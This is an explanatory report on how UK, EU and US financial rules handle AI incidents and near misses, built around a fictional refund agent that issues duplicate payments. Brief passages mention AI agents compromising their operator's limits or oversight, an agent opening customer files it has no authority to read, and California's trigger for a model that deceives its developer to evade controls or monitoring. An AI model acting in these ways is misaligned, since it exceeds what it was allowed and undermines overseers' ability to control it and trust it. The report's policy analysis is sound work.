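# Incident reporting thresholds and near-miss data for AI failures in finance

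## What are AI incidents, near misses and reporting thresholds?

Banks, insurers and other financial firms must tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong in their operations, such as a payment system failing or a thief copying customer records. In the UK that authority, the supervisor, is usually the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which looks after consumers and markets, or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England responsible for the soundness of banks and large insurers. Neither wants a report of every fault, so the rules set a reporting threshold, a test of whether a firm must report an event. Most thresholds are based on harm to customers, markets or the firm itself that has happened or probably will.

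AI failures fit this arrangement awkwardly. A model can make thousands of errors in an hour without harming anyone because a later check catches them, and the supervisor then receives no report. Other industries, especially aviation, collect and study records of such near misses. Whether financial supervisors should do the same for AI, and what reporting threshold they should set, depends partly on what counts as an event.

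### How financial firms use AI

Lenders have scored loan applications with statistical models for decades, and card issuers use similar models to screen payments for fraud. AI agents are newer systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, often by operating other software. *Agents of Change* (2026), an enthusiastic report by the trade body techUK, describes agents that detect fraud during live contact-centre calls, and insurers that use AI to price supply-chain risk.

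The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA, provides the best recent UK figures. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a press report on the results. The share was 75% in 2024, though the regulators warned that the mix of respondents had changed. Of the 105 firms that completed a longer questionnaire covering AI agents, about 80% had deployed them, mostly to advise a person who then decides. Agents can act within preset rules at 46% of the firms and have broad autonomy at only 2%.

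Only 16% of the firms used automated customer communications. For each of the most sensitive jobs (executing trades, initiating payments and approving outcomes for customers), no more than 9% used agents or planned to within a year. Agents may become more common in payments. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* treats agentic payments, in which an agent starts and manages transactions, as an emerging use. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has warned that agents in trading and payments could require changes to regulation, as reported in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

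### An invented example

A fictional bank with one million customers uses an AI agent to prepare refunds, for instance after a disputed card payment or a wrongly charged fee. The agent groups the refunds into a batch, which the bank's payment system sends out. After a model update, the agent prepares 12,000 duplicate refunds worth £1.8 million, an average of £150 each. A daily payment limit stops the batch before any money moves, and staff fix the fault in three hours.

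Variant B is the same up to the payment limit. Somebody at the bank has set the limit too high, so the batch passes and the £1.8 million goes out. The bank must then recover the money from thousands of people, some of whom will have spent it.

The agent behaves identically in both versions, and the difference in harm comes entirely from one number in a payment system that has nothing to do with AI. Judging by the survey, an agent like this would be among the more ambitious in current use because it prepares payments, even though it does not release them.

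### Incidents and hazards

Many catalogues of AI failures build on definitions that Perset and Aranda, in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), wrote for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. An AI incident, on their definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, directly or indirectly. Four kinds of harm qualify:

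- injury to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes the financial system;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD counts both financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. Variant B is therefore an AI incident under the OECD's definition, even if the bank eventually gets its money back.

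An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Perset and Aranda state that near misses belong in this category, which makes the blocked batch of 12,000 bad refunds a hazard. But the category then covers very different things. A payment limit that someone set wrongly is also a hazard, even though nothing has happened yet. In the refund case, a system had already failed, and a safeguard (a check, limit or human review meant to stop a failure before it does harm) stopped the batch at the final check because the limit was set correctly.

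Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "hazard" only for a condition of the system. They divide incidents into near misses, which could have caused harm, and harm events, which did. In the table, "hazard" has the same meaning, but "AI incident" covers only events that cause harm, as in the OECD's definition.

| Term | Meaning | In the refund example |
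|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition that could lead to an incident, whether or not anything has yet gone wrong | The payment limit in variant B, from the day somebody set it too high |
| Near miss | A failure that could have caused harm but did not, because a safeguard stopped it or by luck | The limit stops the batch and no money moves |
| AI incident | An event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or use causes harm | Variant B |
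| Sub-threshold incident | A failure that causes some harm or disruption, but too little to require a report | A much smaller leak: 20 duplicate refunds go out before staff notice |

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared existing definitions of an AI incident and found that they disagree on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, counts a "near harm event" as an incident. In the United States, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, presented a working definition for the National Institute of Standards and Technology under which a misuse or malfunction is an incident only if it caused harm. US federal guidance of October 2026 uses a separate term, "control incident", for cases in which agents compromise their operator's limits or oversight. One body's count of "AI incidents" may therefore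 include events that another would leave out.

### Two meanings of "near miss"

In financial supervision, the term "near miss" has a further ambiguity. The FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026), guidance that does not require firms to report near misses through the incident channel, gives two examples of them. One is a potential incident that the firm thwarted, such as a failed attempt to knock its website offline by flooding it with traffic. The other is an incident that happened but stayed below the reporting threshold because the firm stopped it from growing or otherwise contained it.

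Near misses and incidents that fall below a reporting threshold need different names, because the latter can harm people. If a banking app fails for twenty minutes and a few hundred people cannot pay for their shopping, the bank has had a small incident, not a near miss in the ordinary sense, even though it contained the problem. The term "sub-threshold incident" covers such cases, and "near miss" is better kept for failures that harmed nobody.

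The policy arguments also differ. People who want firms to report sub-threshold incidents think the harm threshold is too high, while those who want near misses reported think harm should not be the only criterion. Firms' evidence differs as well, since small incidents tend to leave complaints and outage records, whereas a near miss may leave only a log entry.

The refund batch is slightly awkward to classify because the agent failed completely and the failure took up three hours of staff time. It counts as a near miss because no customer lost anything and no money left the bank.

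### Why one threshold suits two purposes badly

Supervisors collect incident reports partly so they can respond to incidents. The FCA wants to know quickly how an incident is affecting customers and markets, how the firm is dealing with it, and whether the regulator needs to step in. From March 2027, firms will therefore have to report as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of deciding that an incident meets a threshold. Payment firms will have four hours from first detecting the incident.

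The other purpose of reporting is to learn from incidents. The FCA plans to analyse reports for common themes and share the findings with firms. *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026), the FCA policy statement behind the guidance, describes this as work for the medium to long term. Analysts don't need reports within a day for this purpose, and a complete report that establishes the root cause is more useful to them than an early one full of guesses.

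A high threshold makes sense when the purpose of reporting is to help supervisors respond to incidents. By the time the bank could report its blocked batch, a supervisor would have nothing left to do, and the report would take attention away from outages that are still hurting people. The FCA's thresholds reflect this. A firm must report an operational incident only if it reasonably believes that the incident poses a risk of intolerable harm to consumers, to the soundness of the firm or others in the market, or to the stability and integrity of the market and confidence in the financial system.

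The harm an event causes is a poor measure of how much can be learned from it. The blocked batch and variant B carry the same information about the model update and about whatever testing failed to catch it, and the blocked batch also shows that the limit worked. Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, made a version of this argument in 2023, when he called for AI developers and users to share near misses so that others could learn how serious incidents had been prevented. He pointed out that existing catalogues of AI failures rely on press reports. Those catalogues would miss the blocked batch, because refunds that never left the bank will not make the news.

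Sidhu and colleagues note that wider mandatory reporting may burden both firms and the authority, particularly if staff must read each report by hand. They also cite the argument that only broad reporting reveals harms that look trivial individually but are severe in aggregate. If a supervisor uses a single threshold, a high one will exclude most of the reports it could learn from, while a low one will bury emergencies among minor reports. Separate channels, with their own thresholds and deadlines, would avoid this trade-off but require more administration.

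Using reports to hold firms to account can also make it harder to learn from them. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries and concluded that systems pursuing both learning and accountability are rare, because a firm that expects a fine is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes.

### Why AI near misses are hard to count

If a supervisor asked firms to report near misses, they would first have to decide which errors qualify. This is difficult with AI because many systems produce drafts for a person to check. If an AI agent writes replies to customers and staff correct one in twenty, the process is working as the bank designed it, and few people would call each correction a near miss. A correction looks much more like a near miss if the reviewer was about to approve a letter refusing a valid claim and noticed the error only because a colleague happened to ask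 about it. The two kinds of correction may look the same in the bank's records.

Error rates raise the same difficulty even when no human is involved. A fraud model that screens a million payments a day with 99% accuracy gets 10,000 wrong on an ordinary day, and the bank knew that when it deployed the model. A failure worth recording might be a rise to 20,000 errors, or a run of errors that all affect one group of customers. To detect either, the bank needs a baseline and someone monitoring for changes from it. According to DIGIT, only around half of the firms that completed the long UK questionnaire reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems. Automated monitoring also does not catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

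A reporting scheme also needs a rule for what counts as one near miss. The refund fault could be recorded as 12,000 near misses, one for each payment, or as a single near miss with one cause. Sidhu and colleagues list whether to count every occurrence of a recurring failure as an open problem. If every payment counted, one fault at one bank in a single afternoon could outnumber a year of reports from everyone else. Counting by cause avoids this but hides the scale of the failure, unless the record also gives the number and value of the payments involved.

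Financial regulation already leans towards counting incidents by cause. The FCA's definition of an operational incident includes "a series of linked events", which will often share a root cause. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that EU rules likewise require financial firms to group related technology incidents with the same root cause. Grouping also mattered when they tested ten AI incidents against escalation criteria they had designed. Two of the cases, one involving deepfake images and the other psychological harm to chatbot users, consisted of many small harms that qualified for escalation only when assessed together. This was a desk exercise, so it is weak evidence of how often real supervisors miss such cases, but the same mechanism applies in finance. If the refund agent had issued 30 duplicates a day instead of 12,000 at once,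 the bank's daily loss would have looked small at £4,500, but after 400 days the total would have reached the same £1.8 million.

Incidents can be grouped by cause only if somebody knows the cause. In the refund example that is easy, because every bad payment followed the same update. It is harder when a bank buys its AI from a supplier, which is now common. Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems in the UK survey, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. Suppose ten banks used the same supplier's refund agent and received the same faulty update. Each would see only its own afternoon of bad payments, and might blame its own settings. Without the supplier's help, only somebody with all ten banks' records could notice that a single fault had affected them all.

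## What must financial firms report today, and do near misses count?

If the same faulty update hit ten UK banks badly enough for each to report it, supervisors would have a fair chance of spotting the common cause. On the incident form that takes effect on 18 March 2027, firms will be asked to name the supplier whenever a problem started with a third party. But if payment limits stopped the bad refunds at all ten banks, supervisors would receive no incident forms.

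The rules behind that form cover operational failures in general, whether the cause is a language model or a power cut. Banks in the EU and the United States face similar rules. None of the three sets of bank rules requires firms to report near misses through the incident channel, although they exclude them in different ways. A US regulation for stock exchanges comes closest to an exception.

### The UK rules

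The FCA and the PRA published their final rules in March 2026 and now share a definition of an operational incident. It is an event, or a series of linked events, that disrupts a firm's operations and either interrupts a service to someone outside the firm or affects the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of that person's data. The FCA reads "outside" broadly, to include business customers, other market participants and other companies in the firm's group.

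A firm must report an incident if it reasonably believes the incident meets any of the FCA's three thresholds, which concern consumer harm, the soundness of firms and the stability of the market. The consumer threshold requires a risk of harm that is both intolerable and hard to recover from.

The PRA has its own thresholds, explained in its supervisory statement *Operational resilience* (2026). They concern the firm's soundness, the protection of insurance policyholders and, for the most systemically important banks and insurers, the stability of the financial system. A bank that meets both regulators' thresholds files a single form.

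The FCA added the words "reasonably believes" after consultation, because respondents found its original proposal to cover incidents that "could cause" intolerable harm too broad. The final test depends on what the firm knows at the time, so a bank that initially judges an outage to be minor and reports it once it worsens will face no penalty for the delay. Most firms' 24 hours start only when they decide that an incident meets a threshold, so firms that decide slowly also get some extra time, even though the rule requires them to report "as soon as is practicable". The FCA had previously found that many firms reported incidents several days after detecting them.

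Potential harm therefore counts in the UK, but only once something has gone wrong for somebody outside the firm. A bank whose app has been down for twenty minutes has to consider what will happen if the outage continues. The bank with the blocked refunds has no operational incident to assess, however large the loss that the payment limit prevented, because no customer lost a service and no customer's data changed.

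Both regulators explicitly exclude near misses. The FCA excludes thwarted incidents as well as real ones that the firm contained below the thresholds. The PRA uses "near-miss" only for a potential or "uncrystallised" event, one that neither disrupted a service nor caused a loss of data for an outside user. In practice the two reporting channels have the same scope, because the PRA's thresholds also exclude small incidents that did happen.

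### What firms asked for

About two-thirds of the 61 respondents on the FCA's proposed definition agreed with it, and some asked the FCA to exclude near misses explicitly. The thresholds were more contentious. Of 65 respondents, around 57% agreed with them and 43% disagreed. Some asked whether they would have to report incidents that could have caused harm but they had dealt with in time.

Ten respondents also asked the PRA whether the two regulators agreed on near misses and whether firms should report only incidents with an actual impact. In *Operational resilience* (2026), the policy statement that accompanied its rules, the PRA replied that the regulators did agree and that firms need not report potential events.

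In their accounts of the responses on the definition, neither regulator mentions anyone who wanted near misses included or discusses what supervisors might learn from them. This is unsurprising, because the consultation was about urgent reporting and the firms that would have to report had the most reason to respond. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence about whether near-miss data would be useful. The FCA plans to review the rules two years after they take effect, which would be the natural time to consider that question.

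Some firms wanted quantitative thresholds so that everyone would report the same things, while others wanted more room for judgement. The FCA refused to set any, arguing that a single set of figures would have to fit firms of vastly different sizes and could become overly complex. Firms may set internal numerical limits, but they cannot use them to justify not reporting. The PRA also rejected requests for prescriptive thresholds modelled on the EU's, because the same incident can affect two firms very differently.

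The FCA's case studies for payment service providers do include figures, however. In one, a software change stops customers paying in shops. One provider reports the incident because it affects more than 25% of its normal number of transactions, and another because the affected payments exceed £5 million. In a second case, a supplier's failure leaves more than 50,000 users unable to receive their income. These figures are illustrations, not thresholds, but I expect compliance teams to treat them as benchmarks because they have nothing firmer to use.

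The PRA also regards formal escalation to senior management or the board as a likely sign that an incident has met its reporting threshold, although keeping senior managers informed does not count. This is a sensible shortcut, but it could give firms a reason to avoid escalating borderline cases.

### The other route for UK near misses

Firms that leave a near miss off the incident form may still have to tell the regulator about it. Principle 11, one of the FCA's general principles for firms, requires a firm to disclose anything about itself of which the regulator "would reasonably expect notice". A separate rule, SUP 15.3.1R, covers matters with a serious regulatory impact. The FCA tells firms that have a near miss to consider both provisions and to use their normal supervisory channel. Fundamental Rule 7, the PRA's counterpart to Principle 11, remains in force alongside the new regime.

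A cautious compliance officer might think the FCA would reasonably expect to hear about 12,000 duplicate refunds that never left the bank, because a system that prepares payments failed completely and only one check stopped the refunds. Another might say that the checks worked and the matter is closed. Both positions are defensible, so two banks with identical near misses could easily make different choices about reporting them.

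The information would also arrive in a less useful form. One of the FCA's main arguments for the new regime is that structured data will let it compare incidents across firms. An email or a remark in a meeting has no fixed fields, so somebody would have to code it before it could be used in any analysis. Principle 11 works reasonably well for telling a supervisor about one worrying event at one firm, but poorly for finding out that several firms had the same kind of event.

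Even when UK firms report an incident, the data will often include little about its cause. About 90% of FCA-regulated firms will use a short "standard" form with ten required questions. The form has an optional field for the cause and no separate field for whether AI was involved, and the FCA does not require these firms to update the report later. Banks, large insurers and payment firms must update a longer form as the incident develops and complete it within 30 working days of resolving the incident, or 60 if they cannot meet that deadline.

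### The EU's numerical test

The EU chose the numbers that the UK regulators turned down. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to report "major" incidents involving information and communication technology (ICT). The detailed test is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), and a firm can work through it almost mechanically:

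1. Check that there was an ICT-related incident: an unplanned event that compromised the security of the firm's systems and harmed either its data or its services.
2. Check whether the incident affected critical services. These include systems that support critical or important functions, and any financial service that needs authorisation. A successful malicious intrusion also satisfies this step. If none of these applies, the incident is not major.
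3. If somebody gained malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data losses, the incident is major and the firm can stop here.
4. Otherwise, count how many of the six criteria in the table the incident meets. Two or more make it major.
5. If it falls short, check whether it belongs to a series of recurring incidents that together would qualify.

| Criterion | An incident meets it if, for example |
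|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | It affects more than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of financial counterparts; or more than 10% of the service's average daily transactions, by number or value |
| Reputation | The media cover it, or different clients complain repeatedly |
| Duration and downtime | It lasts more than 24 hours, or takes down a service supporting a critical function for more than 2 hours |
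| Geography | It has an impact in two or more member states |
| Data losses | Damage to data harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | Costs and losses exceed, or will probably exceed, €100,000, before subtracting any money recovered |

The firm must send a first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours and a final one, with the root cause, within another month.

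Incidents count as recurring if they happen at least twice within six months and appear to share a root cause. Firms must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest are exempt. This rule would help with the slow version of the refund fault, in which the agent sends out 30 duplicates a day. At £4,500 a day, the total would pass €100,000 in about three weeks, if the bank treats the money it sent out as a loss. The UK's "series of linked events" could have the same effect, but it sets no time window and doesn't require firms to check.

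Adding up incidents does little to bring near misses closer to a reporting threshold. Twenty blocked batches affect no clients and lose no money, so their combined impact is still close to zero.

### Where EU law already looks beyond harm

Step 3 is unusual because it does not require damage. The European Commission explains that an intrusion may have serious consequences even if its effects are not immediately known, and that malicious access to systems that support critical functions should always count as major. A bank that discovers an intruder in its payment system must report it, even if the intruder took nothing. Legislators evidently dropped the harm test for a type of event they considered dangerous enough.

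The same step probably would not cover an AI agent that strays outside its permissions. If a bank's own agent opened thousands of customer files it had no authority to read, the access would be unauthorised, but nobody would have acted maliciously in the ordinary sense. The bank would then have to count criteria in the usual way.

DORA also lets firms voluntarily notify supervisors of significant cyber threats, which is the closest it comes to a channel for reporting hazards. A threat qualifies only if it could affect critical functions or other parties, has a high probability of materialising at the firm or elsewhere, and could, if it materialised, affect critical services, enough clients or transactions, or more than one member state. When judging probability, firms must consider the capabilities and intent of "threat actors". A faulty model update has no intent, so the channel suits attempted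 attacks much better than AI malfunctions.

### What the EU thresholds caught in 2025

The first year of data suggests that a numerical threshold can capture many fairly harmless events. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, counted 3,383 major incidents in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). That is 0.18 per firm subject to DORA and 0.57 per bank. The true total is higher because the count excludes the roughly 15% of notified incidents that had no final report by early February 2026.

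Almost 60% of the major incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none. About 32% affected no transactions, and another 26% affected fewer than 1,000. Almost 40% of the reports listed a cost of zero, and about another 10% listed less than €1,000.

The ESAs take this as a sign that firms detect and contain problems quickly. That may be part of the explanation, but the design of the test must matter too. Most incidents qualified on downtime or on the number of clients, counterparts and transactions affected. A cross-border banking service that goes down for three hours in the middle of the night can meet the criteria for downtime and geography even if hardly anyone is trying to use it. The cost figures are also unreliable. Firms are supposed to include staff time spent on an incident, so the ESAs suspect that some of the zeros are mistakes, and firms left the field blank in another 15%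 of reports.

EU supervisors therefore already collect reports of many "major" incidents that did little damage. This weakens the claim that a supervisor could not cope with low-harm reports, though it doesn't show that anyone has learned much from them. In most of these incidents a service failed, so they would rarely include an AI error that a reviewer or a payment limit caught in time.

Readers also can't tell from the published figures how many of the incidents involved AI. The ESAs sort root causes into malicious actions, process failures, system failures, human error and external events. An AI refund agent that malfunctions after an update would probably fall under system failures, along with broken storage hardware and ordinary software bugs. System failures account for half of all major incidents.

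The figures also count an event once for each firm that reports it. The ESAs note that a single failure at a shared provider can generate dozens of related incidents. An outage of TARGET2, the euro area's large-value payment system, pushed up the total in February 2025, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal did the same in April. About 29% of the incidents stemmed from a failure at a third party.

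### The cost of sorting, and a dispute about where to send reports

Firms must assess many incidents that turn out not to qualify for reporting, so the number of reports understates the cost of a threshold. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for large banks, makes this point in *DORA incident reporting*, which describes triage involving local entities, front-line teams and branches, with reporting staff on duty around the clock. In the UK, some respondents told the PRA that implementing DORA had cost much more than the PRA expected its own rules to cost, but they gave no new figures that would have let the PRA revise its estimate.

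AFME has an interest in lighter rules, but its objection is fair, and a near-miss scheme with a vague threshold would make the problem worse. However, if banks already triage every incident, they must have some record of the ones they decided not to report. Asking for a periodic summary of those incidents should cost less than building a new process. Near misses that never entered triage would cost more to collect.

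In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying reporting through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. It would create one entry point for incident reports under several laws, including DORA. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes this as a "report once, share many" principle. *EU policy update November 2025* (2025), by CENTR, an association of internet domain registries, notes that the proposal changes reporting deadlines only for the EU's data protection law, so DORA's deadlines would stay the same.

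The European Central Bank warned that the single entry point "is not effective in reducing the reporting burden for financial entities", according to MLex's *EU digital rulebook simplification wins ECB backing with caveats* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They want a national entry point in each country instead of one for the whole EU, The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported, and talks with the Parliament must wait until the Parliament has its own position. The debate so far is about where firms send their reports, and neither option would bring near misses into DORA.

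### The United States

The US banking rule, which the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted in November 2021, begins with a harm test. A bank must notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a "notification incident".

To qualify, an event must first be a computer-security incident, which the agencies defined as an occurrence that results in "actual harm" to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. Despite the name, it need not be an attack, and a failed software upgrade can count. The incident must also have materially disrupted one of the following, or be reasonably likely to do so:

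- the bank's operations, or its services to a material portion of its customers;
- a business line whose failure would cause a material loss of revenue, profit or franchise value;
- operations whose failure would threaten US financial stability.

The agencies originally proposed including potential harm but removed it from the final rule after banks objected that the definition was too broad. The structure is close to the UK's, in that something must actually have gone wrong before the likelihood of worse consequences matters.

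Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2014, applies to stock exchanges, clearing agencies and certain large trading platforms, not to ordinary banks. These organisations must notify the SEC immediately of a disruption, an intrusion or a compliance problem in their important systems, and follow up in writing within 24 hours.

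The urgent deadlines do not apply to events that have no impact, or only a minimal one, on the organisation's operations or on market participants. The organisation must still keep a record of these events, which SEC staff can inspect, and send the SEC a quarterly summary of minor disruptions and intrusions. Minor compliance problems only need to be recorded.

So at least one financial regulator already has two reporting channels, a fast one for emergencies and a slower one for events that did little or no harm. The slower channel is not quite a near-miss scheme, because it only covers events in which a system was disrupted or breached, or broke the rules. If a routine check rejected a bad trade instruction and everything else ran normally, the event might never qualify. Still, the regulation shows that a regulator can ask for reports of low-harm events without requiring them within a day.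 In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the regulation to more organisations, including large broker-dealers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

### A common format without a common threshold

International banks may have to report the same incident under several of these regimes. To make that easier, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published the final version of its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025. FIRE standardises the contents of a report, but each authority still decides which incidents firms must report and how fast.

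The UK form borrows heavily from FIRE. As in FIRE, the FCA classes an incident as open, resolved or closed, and rates its severity by how far up the firm it was escalated. A "low" rating means the relevant teams handled the incident themselves, and a "high" rating means the firm activated its most senior crisis command.

A near miss would fit much of this format. The blocked refund batch has a time of detection, a cause and a list of actions taken, and its severity would be low. But the short UK form has no dedicated field for the safeguard that stopped a failure or the harm that would otherwise have followed. A firm would have to put both in the free-text description, where they would be harder to compare.

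### The refund example under the three bank rules

The table shows how each regime applies to the fictional bank. "Blocked batch" is the original example, in which the payment limit stops the £1.8 million from going out. In variant B, the money is sent.

| Rule | Blocked batch | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| UK incident rules | No report: no outside user lost a service or had data affected | Probably no report: customers' account data are wrong, but the harm is hard to call intolerable |
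| DORA | No report: at most one of the six criteria met | Probably a report: cost, plus at least one other criterion |
| US 36-hour rule | No report: no actual harm to systems or information | Probably no report: no material disruption to the bank or to a material portion of its customers |

The blocked batch comes closest to being reportable under DORA. Staff took three hours to fix the fault, so if the refund agent supports a critical function and was out of use for that time, the incident exceeded the two-hour downtime limit. To be reportable, the incident would also have to meet a second criterion, which it could do if genuine refunds were stuck in the same batch and enough customers had to wait for them.

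Variant B is less clear-cut. Under DORA, the cost criterion is easy to meet even if the bank argues that money it expects to recover isn't a loss, because contacting 12,000 customers and getting the money back would only have to cost a little over €8 per customer. The second criterion depends on what the bank regards as the affected service. If the service is refunds, 12,000 bad transactions are more than 10% of the daily average at any bank that makes fewer than 120,000 refunds a day. If it is payments as a whole, the share could be tiny, and the bank would have to look at other criteria, such as press coverage or whether the incident lasted more than 24 hours.

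In the UK, the outcome depends on the word "intolerable", which the FCA has deliberately left for firms to interpret. Repaying an unexpected £150 could be a serious problem for somebody who has already spent it on rent, but most of the 12,000 customers would manage. The 12,000 are 1.2% of the bank's customers, and both their number and the £1.8 million are well below the figures that were enough on their own in the FCA's payment case studies. A loss of that size wouldn't threaten the soundness of a bank with a million customers. The bank should almost certainly tell its supervisor under Principle 11, but the incident might not appear in the structured data that the FCA intends to analyse.

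## What do the laws written for AI add, and what do they miss?

DORA and its UK and US counterparts treat a faulty refund agent like any other faulty system. Since 2024, legislators have passed reporting laws specifically for AI. The EU's law covers a few uses of AI in finance, such as credit scoring, and California's covers developers of the most capable models. Both generally require a report only after harm. Under voluntary guidance that US federal agencies issued in October 2026, an event can count as an incident if an AI agent oversteps its operator's limits, even if nobody is harmed.

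### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" AI systems. In finance, the most important of these are systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The Act exempts fraud detection from the credit category, and its high-risk list omits trading, payments and motor insurance. The Act's incident-reporting duty therefore misses much of what could go wrong with AI at a bank.

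The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must report any "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
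- serious harm to property or the environment.

In finance, the AI Act adds the most to existing rules by covering breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a credit model starts rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity, the bank's systems keep running and its data stay secure, so DORA would probably not require a report. The AI Act would, because it covers unlawful decisions as well as technical breakdowns.

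Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm, or probably did, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Even two days is much longer than DORA's four-hour deadline, but four hours would make little sense for discrimination, because a bank may have to analyse thousands of decisions before it can tell whether its model discriminates.

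A bank that builds its own credit model is the provider. A bank that buys a model must report a serious incident first to the provider and then to the authorities. For systems that financial firms use in their regulated business, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

Under the AI Act, providers that already report under equivalent EU rules only have to notify breaches of fundamental rights. DORA is the obvious candidate for such rules, and the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 lists it among the overlapping regimes. This exemption avoids duplicate reports but may leave a gap. If an insurer's pricing model overcharged thousands of customers by a serious amount, that could be serious harm to property. The insurer would no longer have to report it under the AI Act, and it might not be an ICT incident under DORA either.

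The definition excludes near misses because it requires one of the four outcomes to have happened. A separate duty comes closer to covering them. A provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate and inform the authorities. Suppose a faulty update makes a credit model reject everyone of a particular nationality, and a reviewer stops the rejection letters before they go out. The bank might have to report the model as a risk even though Article 73 doesn't apply. However, the duty concerns a risk the system presents now, so a fault the bank has already fixed may not count.

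### When the EU duty begins

Article 73 has technically applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little to apply to yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They were postponed partly because technical standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. The rules will now apply to credit scoring and insurance from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

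The postponed sections include those that define a high-risk system and set out most of the duties of providers and users. The amended timetable, in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not mention Article 73. On paper, then, providers of high-risk systems must already report serious incidents, although the definition of a high-risk system does not yet apply. The most natural reading is that banks and insurers need not file these reports before December 2027.

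Financial supervisors will therefore get no useful data from Article 73 for at least another year. There may also be few reports at first, because the Act largely exempts systems already in use until their design changes significantly.

A separate duty for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. It matters to banks indirectly, because many of their suppliers build products on these models.

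### Proposals from financial supervisors

A proposal from India applies more directly to finance. In August 2025, a committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India published FREE-AI, a framework for the responsible use of AI in the financial sector. The committee recommended that regulators create a dedicated AI incident reporting framework for regulated firms and fintech companies. It also wanted regulators to be tolerant of firms that report in good faith, to encourage early reporting.

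The recommendation is not binding, and it leaves regulators to set the threshold. Tolerance would matter most if they included near misses, because a bank can easily keep quiet about a blocked batch of refunds but can't hide a public outage for long.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines that focus on firms' internal controls. Each firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems, assess how important each one is, and manage its risks from development to retirement. Singapore's reporting duty comes from its existing technology rules, which require a bank to notify the authority within an hour of discovering a malfunction that severely and widely affects its operations or materially affects its service to customers. The blocked refunds would stay in the bank's own files. If the authority ever wanted near-miss data, the inventory could help show which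 systems the reports should cover.

Few countries have much in place for AI incidents of any kind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The indicator combines the two, so the share with a working near-miss channel could be smaller.

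### California's threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which the law defines by the amount of computing power used in training. It asks nothing of the banks that use those models. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

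- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

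A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Variant B, in which £1.8 million of duplicate refunds go out, would have to be several hundred times larger to come close. The deception trigger does not require harm, but its link to catastrophic risk still sets a very high bar.

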